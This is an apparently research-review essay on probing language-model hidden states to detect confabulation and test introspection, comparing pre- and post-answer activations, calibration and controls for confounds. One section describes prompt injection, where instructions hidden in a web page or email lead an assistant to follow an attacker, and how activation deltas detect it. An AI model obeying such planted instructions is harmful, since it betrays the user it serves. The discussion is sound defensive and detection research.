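The researchers recommend moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence, since this reduced the calibration error. The improvement may be less general than it looks, because they asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If a model rated every option at 60%, lowering every rating to 40% would bring the ratings closer to the true rate of 25% without making the model better at finding the right answer. On a task where the model is usually right, the same change could make calibration worse.

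Still, the models were too confident in both versions. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they seemed to come from the model.

### Checking an answer against an earlier intention

In that study, an answer counts as the model's "own" only because it appeared in the assistant's turn. The model would not have chosen most of the options. In principle, a model could detect this by comparing the answer with what it had been about to write.

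In the "bread" experiment, Claude seemed to make such a comparison, because planting the concept in its earlier activations made it more likely to accept the forced word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports repeating the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, the researchers planted an unrelated concept to test whether any intervention would have the same effect. They also checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence, so the planted concept hadn't simply overwritten what it had read.

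In Claude Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the layers. In a separate test, the researchers injected a concept and asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. This worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers, where injecting a concept had no effect on whether Claude disowned a word. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms. Even at the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected thought only about 20% of the time.

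The experiment shows that earlier activations affect whether Claude accepts a word, but it is less clear that those activations represent an intention. The researchers planted "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, which might make bread seem like a natural association with, say, a crooked painting. When asked later, Claude could work out that "bread" was a reasonable thing to say without consulting any record of what it had planned. The researchers accept that Claude could be doing something between looking up an old prediction and recomputing it from the input. They also used only one or a few prompts for each test, and models never encounter planted concepts in normal use.

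G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama 3.1 70B without an artificial concept vector. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". Then they asked whether someone had written the start of that reply for it. On five topics where the model reliably detected short openings, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

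Next, the researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The replacement worked even after the reply was complete, so the model must make the comparison when someone asks about the reply. When the model had chosen its own topic and the researchers swapped in a request about a different one, it wrongly reported a prefill on all eight topics they tried, counting any topic where the swap worked at some point in the reply. Swapping from the first generated token worked on five of the eight.

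G. and Lindsey interpret the cached states as a stored intention. But the swap also changes which question the model has stored. If that question is now about haggis, a reply about haggis answers it and a reply about pizza doesn't. The model could therefore judge the reply correctly by checking whether it answers the question, without knowing what it had planned to write. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the planned topic while leaving the question the same.

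Their experiment rules out the explanation that the model identifies a reply as not its own using the surprise signal that raises its entropy when it reads unexpected text. When the researchers added only the part of the swap that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy, the model's verdict didn't change. Adding only the rest of the swap reproduced the full effect.

Tests of injected thoughts in open-source models have had mixed results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated the test extensively and found the results highly sensitive to the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after several controls. Detection in *Latent Introspection* also depended heavily on what the prompt included about introspection. Neither study repeated the forced-word test, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

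### Why earlier states matter for some reports and not others

These experiments seem to conflict at first. Changing the state at the answer colon did not affect Gemma's confidence, but changing earlier states affected whether Claude and Llama accepted their replies.

A model can judge whether "form" is the right word for a hare's nest from the question and the answer alone, without information about how it arrived at the word or even whether it wrote it. To report whether it meant to write "form", however, it needs information about what it was doing before it answered, so the earlier activations are the obvious place to look.

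The experiments also changed different positions. Kumaran and colleagues altered a single token just before the answer. The Claude experiment altered every token of the sentence, and G. and Lindsey replaced the cache for the whole request, so neither of these two shows that the final pre-answer token matters for reports of intention. The result in Gemma doesn't show that confidence is independent of everything before the answer, since the line break can also attend to the question.

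Steering at the pre-answer position can directly change whether the model abstains, because that is where the model either abstains or starts to answer. This is compatible with steering at the same position having no effect on a rating the model gives after its answer is in the text.

The overconfidence results suggest that models don't make much use of the intention check when they rate an answer. Putting an option they would never have chosen into the assistant's turn raised their confidence in it on average, when the check should have lowered it.

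## Using the difference between states to flag confabulation

Probes usually predict errors better from the post-answer state than from the pre-answer state. A developer who records both might hope to learn more from the change between them. For example, if a probe indicates low confidence at the colon before the answer and high confidence at the line break after it, the model's confidence may have risen only because the answer was now in its context.

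### Three ways to compare

The most direct method subtracts one vector from the other and trains a probe on the result:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{post}} - h_{\text{pre}}.$$

Another method trains a separate probe at each position, calibrates both, and subtracts the earlier score from the later one. If the estimated chance of being correct is 0.4 before the model writes "form" and 0.9 afterwards, the difference is 0.5. The remaining method joins the two vectors end to end and trains one classifier on them, which learns how to use them.

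For linear probes, these methods are closely related. A probe on both states computes

$$w_{\text{pre}}^\top h_{\text{pre}} + w_{\text{post}}^\top h_{\text{post}} + b.$$

The joint probe becomes a probe on the raw difference when $w_{\text{pre}} = -w_{\text{post}}$, and an ordinary post-answer probe when $w_{\text{pre}} = 0$. With unlimited training data, it would do at least as well as either. It might do worse with a thousand labelled answers, because it has twice as many weights to fit. Subtracting the states halves the number of weights, but this helps only if the useful information is in the change.

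### What subtraction picks up

The two states belong to different tokens, so $\Delta h$ includes the starting vector of a line break minus that of a colon, as well as whatever distinguishes the end of an answer from the end of a question. These parts are nearly the same for every question, so a linear probe can absorb them into its constant $b$. But they can dominate cruder measures, such as the length of $\Delta h$ or the angle between the two states.

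The parts of $\Delta h$ that vary between answers cause more trouble. Both states carry information about the answer, but subtraction removes only what they encode in the same way, so $\Delta h$ still changes with the answer's wording, length and topic. If the wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, a probe can use length to tell them from the correct ones.

Long responses make this worse because the fact in question may be far from the last token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead uses the internal state at the end of the first sentence, since the answer often appears in that sentence.

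One could also take the second reading at the first answer token, so that only one new word separates the two states. But for any direction $w$,

$$w^\top (h_{n+1} - h_n) = w^\top h_{n+1} - w^\top h_n,$$

so the difference may separate right answers from wrong ones only because $h_{n+1}$ does so by itself. A high score for the transition says little unless the researcher also reports the score for $h_{n+1}$ alone.

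Subtracting scores avoids some of these problems, but it needs a trustworthy score at each position. Using one probe for both would put the scores on the same scale, but the two positions may encode the same property differently. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) offers indirect evidence. The researchers trained probes to read the role a word plays in a sentence, then tested them on word pairs left out of training. Probes on the full residual stream beat chance at the word itself but were only 28.3% accurate at the end of the sentence, well below chance. The paper attributes the low score to the probing setup, and the researchers didn't move a probe from one position to the other, but the result shows that a method that works at one token can fail badly at another.

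Separate probes need separate calibration, which can become inaccurate when the subject changes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correctness probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label when applied to new datasets. Probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse on average than this baseline. If only one of the two scores drifts like this, a gap will appear between them that is unrelated to the answer.

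Even perfect calibration doesn't make the difference a good predictor of correctness. Write $a$ and $b$ for the ideal estimates before and after the answer. Since $b$ already takes the question into account,

$$P(c=1 \mid a, b) = b,$$

and the pre-answer estimate adds nothing. Suppose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on one answer and rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on another. The difference favours the second answer, although the first is more likely to be right.

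Subtracting the pre-answer score from the post-answer score can remove all of the signal that flags confabulation. If writing the answer adds no new information, the post-answer score can still rank answers by how hard their questions are, but the difference is zero for every answer and has an AUROC of 0.50.

The change in confidence from before to after answering might still help explain an error. Two answers with a post-answer confidence of 0.4 are equally likely to be wrong, but if the pre-answer confidence was 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, their errors may have different causes.

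### A precedent from prompt injection

Comparing activations before and after some text has an encouraging precedent in computer security. When an assistant reads a web page or email, it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there instead of the user's. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) called this task drift and tried to detect it from differences in activations, which they called activation deltas.

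They placed the user's request in a fixed template that ended by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then did the same with the request and the outside document together, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. A linear classifier trained on this difference separated clean documents from poisoned ones with an AUROC above 0.99 in six models, even for kinds of attack that weren't in its training data.

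The before and after here surround a document that someone else wrote, whereas the pre-answer and post-answer states surround the model's own words. Both of the readings also come at the end of the same template, so the final words match and their contribution largely cancels. A colon and a line break don't match in this way. (The researchers found that the template may not be necessary, so matching may matter less than one would expect.)

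The biggest difference is that the classifier may have to detect something the model doesn't represent. A model must represent an instruction in some form to follow it, but it can give a false answer without representing that the answer is false. In that case, subtracting one state from the other can't recover that information.

A researcher could use the template by adding the same closing request after the question and again after the answer. Kale's two readings were close to this, but the instructions before them differed.

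### Does the difference beat the post-answer state?

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested the difference as one of 22 ways to detect false answers. They trained a linear probe on $h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$, the length of this vector, and the cosine between the two states. The table compares this probe's AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B with that of SAPLMA, a linear probe on the last token at a single layer.

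| Test set | Difference | Post-answer state (SAPLMA) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench (questions from several fields) | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on supplied documents) | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The difference also scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on three other datasets. But those prompts contained both the correct answer and a false one, so the "before" state could already encode the answer's text. On one of these datasets, a crude comparison of the texts scored 0.98 without using the model.

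That leaves HaluBench as the best evidence for subtraction, and I don't think it is strong. The difference probe also received the length and the cosine, so subtraction may not explain the gap between the two probes. A fair comparison would use the same layers and features and leave out only the "before" state. The paper describes the HaluBench answers as freely generated, but the labels come with the published dataset. Llama 3.3 therefore probably read existing answers instead of writing its own, and the change between states may partly reflect how unexpected those answers were. The paper also says in places that the difference method can't be used on free generation, although its tables give scores for that use.

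The paper reports that no method did significantly better than chance on RAGTruth, so the gap in scores there means little. On TruthfulQA, the post-answer state scored higher than the difference. One study has therefore reported a higher score for the difference on one useful dataset, but it hasn't shown that subtraction was the reason.

Other work uses only the size of the change. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, split the reasoning of three 14-billion-parameter-class models into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the activations in each. Their "net change" is the distance between the first and last averages, divided by the number of segments $N$:

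$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert \tilde h_l^{(N)} - \tilde h_l^{(1)} \rVert}{N},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Without any training, it predicted correct answers to science, maths and route-planning problems with an average AUC of 0.71. The total distance travelled from segment to segment reached 0.74, with correct answers tending to travel less. The difference between the model's top two answer scores reached only 0.59.

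Length may account for some of this. If two traces end equally far from where they started, but one has 10 segments and the other 20, the longer one scores half as much on net change. Wrong answers often follow longer reasoning, so a measure that penalises length will tend to perform well. But Vilas and colleagues found that choosing the shortest of five answers lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with a majority vote, so length alone is a poor guide. They compared their measures with output scores and with changes between layers, but not with a probe on the final state.

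The size of the change is probably less useful for flagging invented facts. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also found more movement in correct reasoning than in incorrect, but the gap was largest in subjects that require reasoning and smaller in those that mostly test knowledge.

There is also evidence that probes can detect hallucinations better from the pre-answer state than from a later one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models, and in those above about a billion parameters, probes worked best just before the first output token. The difference from the fifth position was statistically significant in two models. If the pre-answer state carries the stronger signal, subtracting it may remove much of the signal the developer wanted. In the six larger models, though, confidence scores from the output detected hallucinations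 better than the probes did.

### Giving one classifier both states

A joint classifier receives both states and can learn how much weight to give each, without assuming that the change between them is what matters. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) records the states at the last prompt token and the last answer token side by side because earlier work disagreed about which was more informative.

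*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) used this approach with Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on maths problems. A "student" model pauses during its reasoning and writes a question for a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. Before the teacher replies, the probe uses the student's final-layer states from before and after the question to predict how often the student will reach the right answer. The probe's success therefore can't come from the teacher's help.

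Luo and colleagues report that the two states together predicted success better than either alone, but they don't give the separate scores. Their closest comparison is with an earlier probe that used only the state before the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the earlier probe explained 60% of the variation in success, and the joint probe explained 80%. However, the joint probe also had nearly twice as many training examples and a simpler target, so the improvement may not come from the second state.

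The researchers interpret the result as a shift in the model's internal state. But their probe joins the states instead of subtracting them, so it might simply benefit from having two imperfect readings instead of one. The student is also prompted to write a question that tests a particular step, which may bring out uncertainty that writing an answer wouldn't.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, on factual questions, using answer tokens as well as question tokens improved detection in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, raising AUROC by 1.2 to 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. This shows the benefit of adding the answer, but the case for comparing states depends on how much the question's state improves detection over the answer's state alone.

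*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also doesn't separate the contribution of the change in state from that of the state itself. Its classifier combined the state at the final-answer marker with the change over the last reasoning step and had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for changes in the early steps.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from the model's outputs, then measured how much adding the model's hidden states improved it on the same data splits. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice, even though hidden states can look impressive by themselves. The equivalent test here would start with a detector built from the post-answer state, then add the pre-answer state.

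### Four combinations of confidence

If a developer has well-calibrated scores from before and after the answer and labels each one low or high, every combination has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| Before | After | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model is guessing and says so | The model invents an answer and states it as fact |
| Low | High | Lucky retrieval: the question looked hard, but the answer came | The model reads its own fluent answer and becomes confident in it |
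| High | Low | The model makes a slip, notices it late and can correct it | The model recognised the name, invented the detail and presents it anyway |
| High | High | The model knows the answer | The model has learned something false |

A rise in confidence is the hardest case to interpret. It was reasonable in the Della Street example, where the model had recalled the right name. But models also give higher ratings to answers that appear to be their own, so an invented name could produce the same rise. Asking the question several times may help distinguish the two, since a model should usually recall the same fact again, while an invented answer is more likely to vary. This requires generating more answers, and a model can also repeat an invention.

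A fall is a more natural warning sign, but a correct answer can also cause one if the model found it surprising. A fall after a wrong answer depends on the model detecting its mistake, which it often doesn't do. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, for example, most of Gemma's mistakes would count as "high" afterwards if the developer relied on Gemma's verdict.

Confabulation is plainest when the model's knowledge score is low both before and after it answers, because the model lacked the knowledge throughout. The score might be 0.2 both times, while the score for a familiar fact might be 0.9 both times, so the difference is zero in each case. A developer who flags only large changes would miss the confabulation, though either score alone would catch it. The pair of scores is therefore more useful than the difference, but even the pair can't distinguish a known fact from an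 error the model has learned.

### Errors that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines learned errors. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but also give "Chicago" as his birthplace. Both answers draw on the same strong association between Obama and the city. The researchers call the wrong answer an associated hallucination. They call it an unassociated hallucination when a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

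To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B had 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers.

They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs:

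| Signal | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

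The detectors found unassociated errors easily. For associated errors, detection based on the answer's probability was no better than guessing, and detection based on the last-token state was only modestly better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true.

The sorting method makes part of this result unsurprising. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name about as strongly as a correct answer does, so attention to the name was bound to be a poor way to tell associated errors from correct answers. But the other rows show the same pattern, and disrupting the states directly produced it again.

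Associated errors, which are harder to detect, made up 16% of all errors in the Llama data but about 29% of errors on the most popular third of subjects. For those subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A detector tested mostly on obscure people may therefore do worse on the subjects that users ask about most.

Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new associated ones.

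The last-token state in these experiments comes before the answer, so they don't directly show what happens afterwards. If the association that produced "Chicago" also makes it look right at the line break, both states will indicate knowledge and the difference will be small. But the model may also have learned that Obama was born in Honolulu. Reading the finished sentence could then lead it to recall that fact, and its confidence might fall. Measuring the state again after the answer could be most valuable in such cases. To test this, researchers would need to sort errors as Cheang and colleagues did and then probe the post-answer state for each kind.

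### How many flags would be right

Even a detector with good scores can produce mostly false alarms when confabulation is uncommon. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are confabulated, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the other answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not confabulated | 180 | 720 | 900 |
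| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags are right, or about 31%. The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{d\,q}{d\,q + f(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that are confabulated, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. If only 1% of answers were confabulated, about 4% of flags would be right. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% would raise the original 31% to 64%, so for a developer, reducing false alarms may matter more than catching a few extra errors.

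The detector is still informative. A flagged answer is three times as likely to be confabulated as an average one, and only 2.7% of unflagged answers are confabulated, compared with 10% of all answers. Whether the detector is good enough depends on what is done with the flagged answers. Checking 260 answers to find 80 mistakes may be worthwhile, but replacing all 260 could spoil many of the 180 that were fine.

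Luo and colleagues had this problem when they used their probe to decide when the student should consult the teacher and rewrite a step. When they checked at fixed intervals, 29.7% of the runs they flagged would have been wrong without help, compared with 51.4% when an external scoring model also helped choose the moment. With the scoring model, accuracy rose by 19.3 points where all five of the student's original attempts had been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points where all five had been right. The second group was much larger, and the net gain across all flagged runs was only 0.22 points.

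## Confounds and the controls that expose them

A probe can predict errors well without detecting much about the model's knowledge. It may instead detect differences between the text of right and wrong answers, or signs that a question is hard. Until researchers test these explanations, a high AUROC shows only that something in the activations correlates with correctness.

### Mistakes that are visible in the text

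Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a list of logical premises. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether each conclusion was correct, and a classifier to predict the same thing from ten features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 on logical structures that weren't in the training data, and the probe had 0.818. Combining them didn't help. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so most errors were visible in the text.

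Those scores used strict labels from two other language models, which judged the conclusions independently. With keyword-based labels instead, the probe and the ten features did about equally well (0.856 and 0.870). But keyword overlap partly measures how an answer is written, so any state that encodes the wording will predict the label. The strict judges accepted 5.5% of conclusions, while the keyword rule accepted 15.7%. A token limit can also distort labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of a model's answers to school maths problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could read were correct.

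A probe applied before the model answers can't detect mistakes in the answer's text, but it may still detect how hard the question is. Villuri and colleagues found that four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the depth of the proof, outperformed every pre-answer probe on new structures. Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length, which controls for only one of these measures.

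Pre-answer probes sometimes predict correctness much better than simple baselines do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares these probes with the best of four classifiers that use only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on the study's own questions, the probe was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on two public trivia sets, it was 21 to 25 points more accurate.

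An accuracy figure can look less impressive beside simple baselines. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used activations at the first output token to predict whether an answer would be correct, with about 75% accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, the accuracy was 75.9%, but always guessing "correct" would have scored 69.9%, and asking the model for its confidence after it answered scored 78.9%.

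### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues had models check conclusions instead of writing them, to remove clues from the answer. They showed Qwen3-0.6B premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time.

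A probe at the answer token separated valid conclusions from false ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The answer was always the same word, so the probe can't have used it to tell them apart. The problems came from 30 proof structures, each written for 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure they had left out of training.

The probe could still have been detecting whether a conclusion sounded plausible. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, and 0.933 on conclusions made false by negation. But for false conclusions that kept the same words and swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. So the model computes something about whether a conclusion follows, although plausibility accounts for a good part of the 0.964.

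The researchers then looked at the logit margin of YES over NO, which ranked valid conclusions above false ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, which it was on every trial, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Suppose the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for a false one. The model would answer YES to both, but a threshold of 2.9 would separate them. When the researchers set the threshold at about that level, using only the other proof structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

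Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%), mainly because it shifted the margins until they were centred on zero. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy with adjusted threshold | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
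| 8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model for a different reason: 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.

To set the threshold for this repair, a developer needs either labelled examples or the true share of valid conclusions, which was exactly half here. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the prompt also worked less well on other phrasings.

### Do models know more than they say?

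The 0.6B model's internal state held information that its written answers did not reflect. Most of it was already in the output scores, but the answers missed it because the cut-off was in the wrong place. A developer who can see those scores could recover that part without reading any activations. To show that information is hidden inside the network, a probe has to beat the margin as well as the written answer. Here the probe beat the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest.

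Villuri and colleagues also tested a task where a false statement can't sound less plausible than a true one. The model read a list of moves on a grid and checked a claim about the final position. On long paths, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little knowledge to find. On short paths, the values were 0.587 and 0.704, a larger gap than in the logic task, so the margin doesn't always capture nearly all of what the probe detects.

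Better evidence for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer never came up, they added it to the list. They then measured knowledge of a question as the share of pairs that a scoring method puts in the right order:

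$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer scored higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Of the six answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of writing them put three pairs in the right order, so $K = 0.375$. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true gave $K = 0.625$. A linear probe on the state after each answer ordered all eight pairs correctly.

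Averaged over the three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than the $K$ of the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. Comparing answers to the same question also rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. But correct and incorrect answers may still differ in wording. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers that the model considered most probable and on wrong answers sampled at high temperature, which makes odd wording more likely, so the probe could have learned partly to prefer tidy answers. That preference wouldn't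 explain why it chose "Volvo Buses" over "BMW". A classifier given only the text would show how much the wording matters.

Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples had a small practical benefit, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Inside-Out still shows that the output scores the researchers tried miss some of the model's knowledge, but Villuri and colleagues show that researchers can easily overestimate how much.

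### A signal that survives some controls

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests a probe during reasoning, before the model states an answer. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. An earlier version of the study used activations from just before the final-answer line and called them "strictly pre-answer". A later check found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point.

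The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, and only responses that haven't yet stated an answer. A probe on the model's activations on these tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the tokens' probabilities.

Difficulty explains much of that advantage. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token probabilities and six facts about each question together scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

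The study then compared pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. The question's difficulty can't explain a difference in scores within a pair. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, so the activations carry some information about the particular attempt.

However, the text may contain the same information. On the first set of puzzles, a language model trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens had an AUROC of 0.770. On the 73 pairs from the second set, a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words, was right 75% of the time. The probe may be detecting how soon a response will reach its answer. It was right 76% of the time in pairs where the incorrect response went on to reach its answer first, but only 52% of the time in the others. On school maths problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with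 guessing.

The probe can still give an early warning without a second model. But a reader of the text does about as well, so these results don't show that the activations contain a private judgement.

### Control tasks and held-out data

A probe with enough weights can also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label and training probes to predict it. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

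A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network did slightly better on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The neural network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

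In a before-and-after comparison, a probe can also exploit position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in probes that predict whether patching a state from a chain of thought will recover the answer. Patching earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the main tests, every probe beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

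Shuffling labels doesn't rule out difficulty or answer length as confounds, though. Both correlate with correctness, and shuffling removes that correlation too, so a probe that detects only answer length would easily pass the test.

Testing a probe on new questions is just as important. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after a user asked the model to answer again. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the score rose on answers that stayed wrong. But the probe had been trained on those same questions. It separated its training answers perfectly, so the wrong ones started with scores near zero and had almost no room to fall.

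Tran then repeated the test with questions the probe hadn't seen. The rise appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) and Llama 3 8B, but not in the other four models. The score fell in two of those, Mistral and Phi-4. Even in Qwen, the probe's confidence grew while the answer was still wrong.

New questions aren't always different enough from the training questions, because when many share a template, a random split puts near-copies in both training and test data. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole proof structures.

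### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information, as with the confidence signal at Gemma's answer colon.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes on models that process nested brackets could read how deeply the brackets were nested, a distance, and which bracket was currently open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention that picks out the open bracket made performance collapse. Removing a direction and measuring the effect on behaviour is called amnesic probing. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the researchers who introduced this method found that how well a probe can read a property needn't correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

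Steering can also test use, but it needs other controls besides random directions like those Cox and colleagues used. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal made most of its false answers begin like refusals, often with "As", but only about a third became complete refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing any activations also turned about a third into refusals. So the steering seems to have worked by changing how the reply began, and there is no sign that it made the model more aware of what it didn't know.

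### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

Some controls matter only when researchers compare two positions. The two readings should come after the same closing words, as in the work on prompt injection, and the probes should have the same design, training questions and labels. Information may be clearest at different layers before and after the answer, so researchers can choose the best layer separately at each position, provided they search the same set of layers both times and use only training data to choose. If they search more layers at one position, that position will tend to look better by luck.

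The post-answer state also comes later in the text, and extra text changes activations whatever its content. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured this for worked examples in a prompt by replacing them with random text of the same length and comparing how far the model's state moved. Random text produced 79% of the movement that real examples did in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% in Granite 8B. The total movement didn't predict whether the examples helped, but the movement left after subtracting the effect of random text did, at least on one task and with only ten models.

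The equivalent control for answers is to replace the answer with a neutral text of equal length and train a probe on the state that follows. If this probe predicts correctness as well as the post-answer probe, the improvement comes from the extra tokens rather than from the answer. A bland sentence that a model might write would be better than random words, because random words are surprising and models represent surprise.

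Another control is to have a different model read the written answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. The probes worked nearly as well on text from other models, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on four models that hadn't written the text detected unsupported statements with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. So a post-answer probe can do well without access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.

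Researchers can also keep the same reading model but replace its answer with one written by another model. If the post-answer score depends on whether the answer matches what the reading model was about to write, the score should change. The two answers should be equally correct and about equally probable, since a difference in correctness or probability may also change the score.

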